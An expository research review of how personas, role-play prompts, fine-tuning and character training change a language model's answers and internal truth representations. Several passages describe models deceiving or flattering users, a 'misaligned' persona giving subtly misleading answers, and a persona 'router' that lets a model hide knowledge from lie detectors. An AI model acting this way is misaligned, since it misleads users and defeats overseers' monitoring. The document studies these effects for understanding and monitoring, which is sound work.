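# How far personas and assigned worldviews change a language model's answers, and whether its knowledge stays accessible

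## What an assigned persona is and what it would mean for knowledge to survive it

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. One model can take on many personas. A persona is the character, identity or role in which the model answers, and the helpful assistant that most users meet is one example. An assigned worldview is a set of beliefs, true or false, that somebody tells or trains the model to hold. This report uses "frame" to mean either a persona or an assigned worldview.

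*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882. The character claims to know nothing of DNA but says without hesitation that natural selection alters species. The instructions for such a role fit in a paragraph. They give the model a name, a place and date (Victorian England, about 1882) and a manner of speaking (careful, modest, hedging on speculation). They list what Darwin knows and rule out Mendelian genetics, DNA, molecular biology and anything after 1882. They also forbid the model to break character or mention that it is an AI.

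The instructions name DNA, so the word is in the model's input when the model denies having heard of it. The model could produce that denial just by matching the word. But to also profess ignorance of the double helix, which the instructions never mention, it has to connect the two, and that requires some knowledge of modern biology. This leaves open what has changed in the model, if it still needs the knowledge it disclaims.

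### Weights, prompts and activations

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens (words or parts of words) so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats.

The model acquires this ability in pretraining, when an optimiser adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts a vast body of human text well. Most of what the model knows about DNA gets into the weights at this stage. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through post-training, which covers all the later stages of training. These include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples.

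A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation, and it does not change the model's weights. A prompt that tells the model to answer as Darwin therefore cannot delete what the model knows about DNA. Once the operator removes the prompt, the same model will explain DNA if asked. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so it could in principle damage or overwrite the knowledge stored in them.

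A language model uses its weights to compute activations, which are long lists of numbers for each token at each layer, and produces its words from them. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model from Meta that Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used, has 8,192 of these numbers per token at each layer. Activations also depend on the text so far, so a prompt can change them without changing the weights. This is why researchers examine activations for effects that might not be apparent in the model's words.

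### Four things a frame could change

The most obvious thing a persona can change is the model's voice. If a model playing Darwin gives a modern account of heredity in cautious Victorian sentences, the persona has changed only the voice.

A persona can also change the model's stated answers. Asked about DNA, a model playing Darwin says it knows of no such thing. The persona may change the model's reasoning too. If a user asks why a child resembles a grandparent more than either parent, the question contains no term unknown to Darwin. The model might work towards an answer from Victorian ideas of inheritance, or it might reason from genes and then restate the result in Victorian terms. Finally, the persona may change how the model represents truth internally. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, though Darwin's contemporaries accepted it. A model playing Darwin may assert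 the sentence while its activations still look the way they do for falsehoods, or its activations may change as well.

In Sturgeon and colleagues' operational definition, a model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim, defends it under challenge, reasons from it and represents it internally as true. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. A change in one of these four respects is poor evidence of a change in the others. Sturgeon and colleagues measured several of them separately and found that prompting a model into a historical role changed what it said, with little change in what it represented as true.

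### Absent, unspoken, or still at work

A model can output "I know nothing of DNA" for quite different reasons. The knowledge may be absent. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It gives France, the 2018 winners, as the champions, and no change of prompt will produce the right answer because the weights don't contain it.

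The model may have the knowledge but not express it, as when a model prompted to play Darwin leaves out something that the same weights would explain under another prompt. The knowledge may also still shape the answer. For example, a Darwin who has never heard of DNA might "speculate" that heredity must reside in a long molecule, coiled in the nucleus and written in four letters. This answer follows the wording of the instructions but reveals what the model knows. A character's use of information that the character could not have is usually called a leak.

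Whether a model's own knowledge should keep shaping its answers under a persona depends on the persona's purpose. It spoils a historical simulation by letting in facts that nobody knew at the time, but a tutor with a pirate's accent needs it to get the arithmetic right.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest a rough way to tell some of these cases apart from a model's answers. If the model is making things up, its answers will vary widely in meaning when a user regenerates them. If it has the wrong fact in its weights, it will repeat much the same falsehood each time. A model playing a deceptive character may be just as consistent within one context, but its answers are likely to change with the context, because a good deceiver tells different people different things. In their example, a dishonest car dealer meets one buyer who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows the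 age but not the mileage. A user who plays both buyers in separate conversations can catch the lie. The same logic applies to a model playing Darwin. If it stops denying knowledge of something when the persona prompt is removed, that suggests it had the knowledge all along. A denial that persists in every context tried is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because another context might still reveal it.

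### How a truth probe works

Researchers can study how a model treats truth internally with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built their probes from short, uncontroversially true or false statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means in English. They fed each statement to models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and recorded the activations at the end of the sentence, where information about the whole statement seems to collect. These activations represent each statement as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

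Their simplest probe takes the average point of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average point of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result is a direction running from false to true. A new statement with centred activation x gets the score σ(θᵀx), where θᵀx measures how far x lies along that direction and σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. Other researchers fit the direction by logistic regression instead.

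Marks and Tegmark give evidence that θ tracks truth rather than something that merely accompanies it, such as how probable the sentence is. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, although the two sets share neither topic nor sentence form. Some of their data also separates probability from truth. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false, and probes they trained on probable versus improbable text did worse than chance on statements of this kind.

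To test whether the model uses a direction θ, researchers added it to the activations of false statements partway through the computation and had the model label each statement TRUE or FALSE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, one such direction scored 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model, which shows that the model uses that direction, at least for this task.

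Tests on uncontroversial statements could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", because the two coincide for such statements. They differ when a model is assigned the persona of Darwin. For example, the aether does not exist, but people once commonly believed it did, so a probe that partly tracks common belief would misread the sentences of interest.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason why a model would have a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, a network predicts text better when it tracks which kind it is processing. Their one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If large models acquire their truth direction the same way, it is related to the kind of text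 being processed, which a persona changes.

To interpret a probe's scores under a persona, Sturgeon and colleagues rescale them so that the model's average score is 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. A false claim that rises from 0 to 0.3 has moved three tenths of the way toward the average true statement. They rely more on differences between conditions than on raw scores, because putting a statement into chat format is enough to shift the raw score.

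Two findings from 2026 are reasons to be careful with any such number. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths in Llama 3.3 70B. The same probes almost entirely failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, an instruction much like a persona prompt, or when the model had changed its answer to please a user. In those cases they ranked true above false about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on all the kinds of case together did well on all of them, so the information was present and the narrower probes had missed it.

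In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, a probe of the model's representations scored false answers as more factual than true ones. They then trained a sturdier probe on data that included opposite-day examples and tested it on replayed conversations in which a model comes to claim consciousness or describes itself as a god. Its readings stayed roughly the same on general science questions but inverted on the questions at issue in the conversation. A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. So a probe that works on neutral facts may still fail on the facts a persona is about.

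### The role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues proposed role-play as a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people. They distinguish the simulator (the base model plus the machinery that samples text from it) from the simulacra, the characters it produces. A character can have beliefs in the sense that a character in a play has them, but the simulator has none. They describe this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no authentic voice beneath the characters.

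They compare the model to an improviser, since it has no script and settles the character as it goes. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that claims to have thought of an object hasn't chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A model assigned the persona of Darwin is likely to leave the character unsettled in the same way. Whether this Darwin has read Mendel may be undecided until somebody asks, and the answer may differ between runs.

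The account makes a fairly definite prediction that knowledge survives a persona. The simulator can do at least everything that its characters can do between them, so one character's ignorance does not remove knowledge from the simulator, and another character can supply what Darwin lacks. The account is much less definite about activations. Shanahan and colleagues expressly decline to say whether characters are explicitly represented inside the model, so neither a flat probe reading nor a large shift would refute them. Lampinen and colleagues (Shanahan among them) consider their inverted readings consistent with role-play. The 2023 paper is about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the line between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Nearly every persona deployed today runs on a model with a great deal of such training.

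### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to those models. The three work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and they say plainly that the core idea is not new with them. In their account, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and post-training updates it, with each training example serving as evidence about who the assistant is. In the notation of probability, for a training example with input x and output y:

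P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Training a model on an answer shifts weight toward the characters who would have given it. The result is still a distribution over characters, so a prompt or earlier conversation can narrow it further. To predict the system's behaviour, one asks what the assistant character would do.

The theory treats the model as an author writing a character. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. A more exotic possibility is that the number is a coded message to readers, and only this would count against the theory. When a model playing Darwin is ignorant of DNA, the author clearly knows better. The theory therefore predicts that a model given a persona by a prompt keeps its knowledge, even when the character does not voice it.

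This account predicts that fine-tuning a persona into a model will change many of its answers together. Marks and colleagues cite a model that other researchers had trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct in 1882, although no one had trained it on the number of states. Someone who uses those bird names is more likely to live at a time when there are 38 states, and the model generalised accordingly. A developer who fine-tunes a model only to change its writing style may therefore also change the worldview reflected in its answers.

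Some evidence from inside the models fits the view that post-training selects among characters that already exist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in activation space that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and that these early directions still steer the finished model after post-training. This does not show that post-training adds nothing, and Marks and colleagues themselves point to studies that found features specific to post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one case. Much of their other evidence was already known when they wrote, so it supports their theory less than correct predictions of new results would.

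### Who else might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains, and they describe several competing views. These views differ mainly on whether anything besides the character has goals, but they also have implications for what happens to the model's knowledge.

On one extreme view, called the "shoggoth" after H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, the network has alien aims of its own and uses the persona as a mask. It could then use anything it knows to pursue those aims, whatever the character says. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system, or a physics engine that simulates a world with a person in it. It uses its knowledge to work out what the character would say and has no aims of its own. Another possibility is that a second, human-like persona plays the first as an actor would, faithfully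 or not. Or the network may be simulating a whole story, in which a helpful character will turn bad in a later chapter without having planned to.

The router view, which matters most for testing knowledge, holds that post-training may build a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows of events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice and have her lie, or it might just as well learn to switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The wording could be identical in both cases, and the weights hold the answer in both. A detector that looks for internal signs of lying could therefore work if the model is playing Alice, but it would find nothing if the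 model has switched to Bob.

The observations of Marks and colleagues do not settle the matter, as they acknowledge. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a request for a poem about cats by continuing the text as a fragment of a computer file, much as a base model would. This fits poorly with the shoggoth view. A coin-flip test points the other way. They wrote a user message that promised the model a pleasant probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, completing the user's sentence, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model mostly stayed near even odds. The assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice, so the view of the model as a pure prediction engine is also too simple. They suggest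 that the assistant's traits may leak into other personas, in which case a model assigned the persona of Darwin could keep some of those traits.

They also expect that much heavier post-training could make models less persona-like, although they had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

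## Giving a model a persona and checking that it has taken it up

There are four common ways to give a model a persona: a system prompt, example exchanges placed in the context, persona fine-tuning and character training. Only the last two change the model's weights. Sturgeon and colleagues tried all four on the same 15 historical personas (ten real people and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler), which allows a fairly direct comparison.

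### System prompts

A system prompt needs no data beyond a description of the character, such as the paragraph of instructions for Darwin. Anyone who can set a system prompt can test it within minutes, and removing it leaves the model unchanged.

Later text in the context can override a persona set by a system prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models personas such as "sarcastic" and "poetic", then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given their persona only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

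The form of the description also matters. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) had models rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people. It compared a style description of one or two sentences with separate settings for features such as punctuation, emoji and typing errors, and a model judge preferred the separate settings for style. The models nearly always followed the emoji setting but barely shortened messages for terse characters. These personas were simulated users, so the result may not carry over to assistants, but separate settings are easy to try.

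### Example exchanges

A builder can also give the model a persona through examples, without describing it. Each example is a question with an answer in character, and the model continues the pattern.

In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt without naming him. Each fact was harmless by itself, such as being born in Austria near the German border. For each number of facts, they asked the model five biographical questions 20 times each. With about six facts, half of the answers identified the speaker as Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. Answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned, with the average score falling from about 92 to about 53 on a 0–100 scale, though none of the facts concerned ethics or politics.

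The share of in-character answers rises along an S-shaped curve as the number of facts grows. This fits the persona selection model, in which examples are evidence about the character. If each new fact multiplies the odds of the persona by a similar factor, the persona's probability stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off.

The method seems to work only with characters already very familiar to the model. Up to 90 examples with archaic bird names produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on such names had produced the model that answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century. With 32 facts, only half of the identity answers across Sturgeon and colleagues' 15 personas were in character. The rate was 80–100% for some famous figures and zero for more obscure ones.

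When a reader reran part of the experiment, the model's output included a comment that the user seemed to be putting together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen such comments too, and that a persona induced by examples is "largely role-play".

### Persona fine-tuning

Persona fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the persona. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential example. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a character's Wikipedia article and had it list scenes that probably took place in each period of the character's life, then write each scene as a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. They did this for nine characters, from Socrates to Lord Voldemort, producing an average of about 1,600 scenes and 750,000 words per character. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B on each character's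 scenes, which took about an hour per character on eight graphics processors.

A convincing Beethoven should not be able to program, so the training data also included fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character could not know and the character responds with confusion. When an interviewer asked how to write a quick sort in Python, the Beethoven model trained without these scenes answered the question, while the one trained with them asked what the phrase meant. ChatGPT, prompted to play Beethoven, denied knowing Python but then compared composing with arranging the elements in "a sorting algorithm", a term Beethoven could not have known.

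Shao and colleagues call this "knowledge forgetting", but they also describe the models as "pretending to be unaware". Interviewing a model can't show whether it has forgotten or is pretending, and either is enough to make its performance convincing.

 A builder who needs real ignorance would have to go further, for instance by training a new model only on old text.

Sturgeon and colleagues needed much less data. They wrote one set of 300 questions for all 15 personas, had Claude Sonnet 4 answer them in character, and discarded replies that broke character. The questions are general, such as whether people can truly change or which smell brings back a memory, so the model learns outlook and manner from the answers more than Victorian science. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Document fine-tuning uses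 the same kind of training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true, to change the model's beliefs rather than give it a character.

The main advantage of fine-tuning over a prompt is that the persona becomes harder to remove. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then filled the context with ordinary assistant answers to try to undo the persona. This restored 68% of the lost alignment in a model fine-tuned for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes.

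### Character training

Character training uses preference comparisons and self-description to teach a model a character that has been described in writing. AI companies use it to shape their assistants but have not published the full details. Maiya and colleagues released the first open version and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B with 11 personas.

The process starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers also write several prompts relevant to each statement, and a model expands these prompts into a longer list.

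A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answers these and other prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, which is the model in training, answers the same prompts without it. Each prompt x now has a preferred answer y⁺ from the teacher and a rejected answer y⁻ from the student. Direct preference optimisation trains the student on these pairs by reducing the loss

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

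Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before training, and β (0.1 here) sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two. The loss falls as training makes the teacher's answer more likely and the student's old answer less likely.

In the last stage, the student writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 self-descriptions in response to ten prompts, one of which asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides in the same persona. A Llama model with the "nonchalant" persona explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

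This last stage makes the persona hold up better. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply of a conversation in its usual assistant voice, and the trained model then replied to "Tell me more". A classifier used the second reply to guess which of the 11 personas the model had been trained on. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for the three models after preference training alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after the full process. A model judge rated the character-trained answers more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

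Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, and their figures mostly support this. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the "loving" persona changed each model's score by about two points or less. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the same persona lowered Qwen's score from 54.7% to 47.4%. The deliberately "misaligned" persona lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%. That persona's constitution tells the model to give subtly misleading answers, so the score may have dropped because the model was acting in character rather than because it had lost the knowledge.

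### Scoring uptake

Uptake is the degree to which a model speaks and identifies itself as the assigned persona. Sturgeon and colleagues scored it in two ways, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. For identity, they asked five questions about things like name, birthplace and occupation, five times each, and counted the answers in character. For worldview, they used five open prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had the judge rate each answer from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). They published these averages for Llama 3.3 70B, without a figure for character training:

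| Method | Identity | Worldview |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | 59.0 |
| 6 example facts | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 32 example facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| Persona fine-tuning, with system prompt | 98.4% | 86.8 |

A model can easily pass an identity question just by repeating the name in its system prompt. Identity questions would also not have revealed the 28-point difference in worldview between prompting and fine-tuning. A model can also use a name without having been given the character. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?*, users have reported that two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, identify themselves as Claude, which may be because their training data contains Claude's output.

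Open worldview questions are harder to pass by copying, but the rating measures how much an answer sounds like the character. A judge might give a high mark to modern opinions in good Victorian prose. A high score is also no evidence that the model would stand by the opinion if challenged.

Personality interviews and questionnaires rely on the model's description of itself. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier research where these self-reports matched people's impressions of the model only weakly, and where persona prompts mainly changed the self-reports and affected behaviour less. They instead test which traits the model chooses. A system prompt offers two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge infers the choice from the answer, and the researchers use 25,000 of these choices to calculate an Elo rating,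 as in chess, for each trait. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the "loving" constitution it was 0.87, so the three models now chose much the same traits. One weakness is that GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, which may have biased the results towards its own version of a character.

Nearly all of these scores depend on a model judge, and judges can be poor at recognising characters. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models two turns of dialogue from novels, screenplays and educational videos, and asked which of four or five people had spoken the second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human participants. The test overstates the problem for ordinary cases, because it kept only dialogues on which another model did badly, and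 newer judges may do better. But the study also found that models rely on surface cues such as speaking style, and a judge that does so will mistake a convincing style for an accurate portrayal. Fine-tuning judges on role-play data did not help, but models trained to reason did better. GPT-3.5, which scored the *Character-LLM* interviews, is much older than the leading models in this test.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied two rubrics for unsafe advice to the same 547,156 answers. Under one rubric, 25.4% of the answers were unsafe, and under the other, 4.3% were. Differences like this make it hard to compare uptake rates between papers, and anyone choosing between two methods should score both with the same judge and rubric.

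### From familiar prompts to unfamiliar ones

A builder can train and test a persona on only some of the prompts that users will send. Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the frequency of a persona's behaviour on familiar topics predicts its frequency on new ones. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They then measured how often the models behaved the same way on other topics, such as cooking or home repair.

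The two rates follow a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_familiar)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repair, a single straight line accounted for 97% of the variation across all the models and training settings (R² = 0.97).

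A better test is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median R² was then 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about ten percentage points. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction did worse than guessing the left-out model's average. So the line gives a useful estimate for a new model, but it doesn't replace testing that model.

Changing the learning rate, length of training or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the line without changing its slope. Using them to keep a persona from spreading would also weaken it where it was wanted.

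The slope from medicine to home repair did change with the choice of layers. It was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were zero, a rate of 84% on medical questions would correspond to about 74% on home repair in the first case and 64% in the second. They also compared pairs of runs that had reached nearly the same rate on the familiar topic. Training the last layers reduced the spread by a median of only 2 percentage points across all pairs, but by a median of 28 points where both runs had reached at least 50%. The choice of layers therefore matters mainly once the model has learned the behaviour well.

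Flattery was an exception. It appeared on new topics about as often as on familiar ones, whichever layers the researchers trained. Both personas in this study are single traits, so the results may not hold for a whole character such as Darwin, with a biography and a set of period beliefs.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a persona in a model's activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that takes the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and generates prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the activations for the two sets of responses, much as the simple truth probe is the difference between those for true and false statements. Mukherjee and colleagues built a vector for unsafe advice in the same way at each layer of a model.

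Researchers test such a vector by adding it to the model's activations, as they did with the truth direction. This is called steering. Anthropic found that adding the "evil" vector made two small open models talk about unethical acts, and that adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. Steering can also give a model a persona, but it is hard to tune. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama to be sarcastic, its output degenerated into long strings of capitals and hyphenated words.

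To monitor a trait, a builder can measure how strongly its vector is active. Anthropic tested system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the vector's activity before the response predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. A builder could use this to check whether a prompt for a gruff character also makes the model more hostile, or to watch for persona drift in a long conversation.

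The vectors can also screen data before training. Anthropic used them to pick out real conversations likely to strengthen a trait, and models trained on those conversations did show more of it. A model judge had missed some of these examples. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the sycophancy vector, which matters to anyone collecting in-character dialogue. If the data is needed anyway, adding the unwanted vector during training can limit how much of the trait the model picks up, because the weights no longer have to shift in that direction to fit the data. In Anthropic's tests this lowered MMLU scores barely, if at all, whereas steering against the trait after training made the models less capable.

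Which layer to watch is less clear. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models statements that matched or contradicted 14 political, ethical and personality profiles, and found large differences in activations only in the final third of the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues got the most unsafe advice by steering at a middle layer, and the widest spread by fine-tuning early ones. The studies used different models and personas, but the layer where a persona is easiest to see may not be the one where a change has the most effect. Cintas and colleagues also found that ethical outlooks such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism shared many of the activations that best identified them, while political views were more distinct, so a monitor for one ethical outlook may also respond to another.

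## Telling a change of voice from a change of answer or reasoning

A model can score highly on persona uptake and still give its usual answers in a different voice. To find out whether a persona has changed the answers, a researcher has to compare them with the same model's answers to the same questions under another prompt. The two prompts should differ as little as possible. If one describes a devout rural voter of 70 and the other a helpful assistant, a different answer could come from the age, the religion, the rural background or just the extra text.

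### Changing one attribute at a time

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute. Each prompt contains a short statement about the persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", then a situation and two options, A and B. The model must reply with one letter. The researchers record how probable the model makes each letter, and for model m, question q and persona prompt P they calculate:

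z_m(q, P) = log p_m(A | q, P) − log p_m(B | q, P)

This is the log odds of A against B. It is zero when the two letters are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. The effect of an attribute a is the difference between the log odds under two of its values, vᵢ and vⱼ:

d = z_m(q, P(a, vᵢ)) − z_m(q, P(a, vⱼ))

Suppose a model is asked whether to put some savings into a friend's new business (A) or a bank account (B), and that with a persona who likes risk, it gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20, so z = log(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. With a persona who avoids risk, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, so z ≈ 0.41. The effect is d ≈ 0.98. The model's most likely answer is A both times, so someone who recorded only that answer would conclude that the persona's attitude to risk made no difference.

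A single letter leaves no room for style, so the shift that d measures can't be just a change of voice. But d can be large even when behaviour barely changes. A move from 50% to 67% and a move from 98% to 99% both roughly double the odds, giving a d of about 0.7, so it helps to report how many answers changed as well. The measure also depends on the forced choice, since a model that leans towards A when it must pick a letter may write something else when it can answer freely. Neither d nor the letter shows how the model reached its answer.

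### How far persona effects can be predicted

Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes, from age and religion to meal habits and a liking for pottery. Their questions covered opinions, everyday decisions and judgments of other people's behaviour. They tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pairing a base model with a further-trained version.

They wanted to know whether a simple rule could predict what training does to persona effects. If x is an effect in the base model and y is the same effect after training, the simplest rule is

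y ≈ g x

with one multiplier g, called a gain, for every attribute. A richer rule has a separate gain for each combination of attribute and question type, 171 in all. The researchers fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

Depending on the pair, the single multiplier alone removed about 64% to 79% of the squared error that would come from predicting no persona effect. Separate gains clearly improved on this in only two pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. They helped most in OLMo-3, where they reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, or about 4%. But training changed some effects differently from others. The first stage of OLMo-3's fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question.

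These patterns seldom carried over to another model. The researchers tried all 42 ways of using one pair's gains to predict another's, adjusting only their overall strength. In 40 cases the borrowed gains did worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair, and 29 of those differences were statistically significant. A more flexible method, which could reduce the weight of the borrowed pattern, produced no significant losses or improvements. Anyone studying what "cautious" does therefore needs to measure it separately in each model.

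Rewording the prompt can make an old measurement less useful even when the model stays the same. In one test, the researchers changed the persona from "you" to a third-person profile of a respondent and rewrote the instructions around it. Gains fitted to the new wording then predicted better than the old gains in all six pairs tested. Replacing only the example questions in the prompt did less harm, and the old gains were still useful in four of the six pairs.

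Comparing the old and new gains directly can easily hide this drawback. They correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that correlation came from their shared average. With the average removed, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

When Zhou and colleagues put a trait into a full profile of an invented person, its effect in the base models was only 2% to 10% of its effect in a short prompt. They could not tell whether the other traits or the length of the prompt caused the drop. Either way, a builder who tests "cautious" in a one-line prompt may greatly overestimate its effect in a page of biography.

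### Why a stronger response is not a better likeness

Researchers increasingly use personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, but the model that reacts most to them isn't necessarily the best choice. Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with those of real demographic groups in US surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas matched people less well.

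Much of the problem is that models exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of older people and 45% of younger people agree with a statement. A model that gives 95% and 5% has the direction right but turns a 10-point difference into a 90-point one. Researchers can correct this by dividing all of a model's log odds by one number, called a temperature, which they fit to human answers. Choosing the more responsive version added up to 1.41 nats of prediction error before this correction and at most 0.005 after it (a nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms).

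Changing the temperature can't correct a difference between groups that points the wrong way. On a separate set of survey questions, the models got the direction of the difference right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time. These comparisons show that responsiveness is a bad way to choose a model, but not that responsiveness itself makes a model a poor match, because the more responsive version was always the one with further training.

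### Political personas

Political personas produce large shifts in a model's answers, so they are a good test of whether a shift means what it seems to. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. Respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, and their answers place them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10.

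The persona descriptions, such as one of a national athletics coach from Sri Lanka, had no added political label. Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, which matches the default leaning earlier studies found in language models. Personas covered 37% to 49% of the compass in models with at least 70 billion parameters, compared with 14% to 35% in those with 7 or 8 billion.

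The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. On the social axis, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 moved 3.7 points and the 70-billion-parameter version moved 7.2. The left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right under this label, more than the 1.6 points it moved under the right-authoritarian one. If the researchers had tested only the right-authoritarian label, this model would have appeared to follow it correctly. All the large models moved in the intended direction under both labels, so the fault may be confined to small models, but testing a persona together with its opposite is an easy way to find it.

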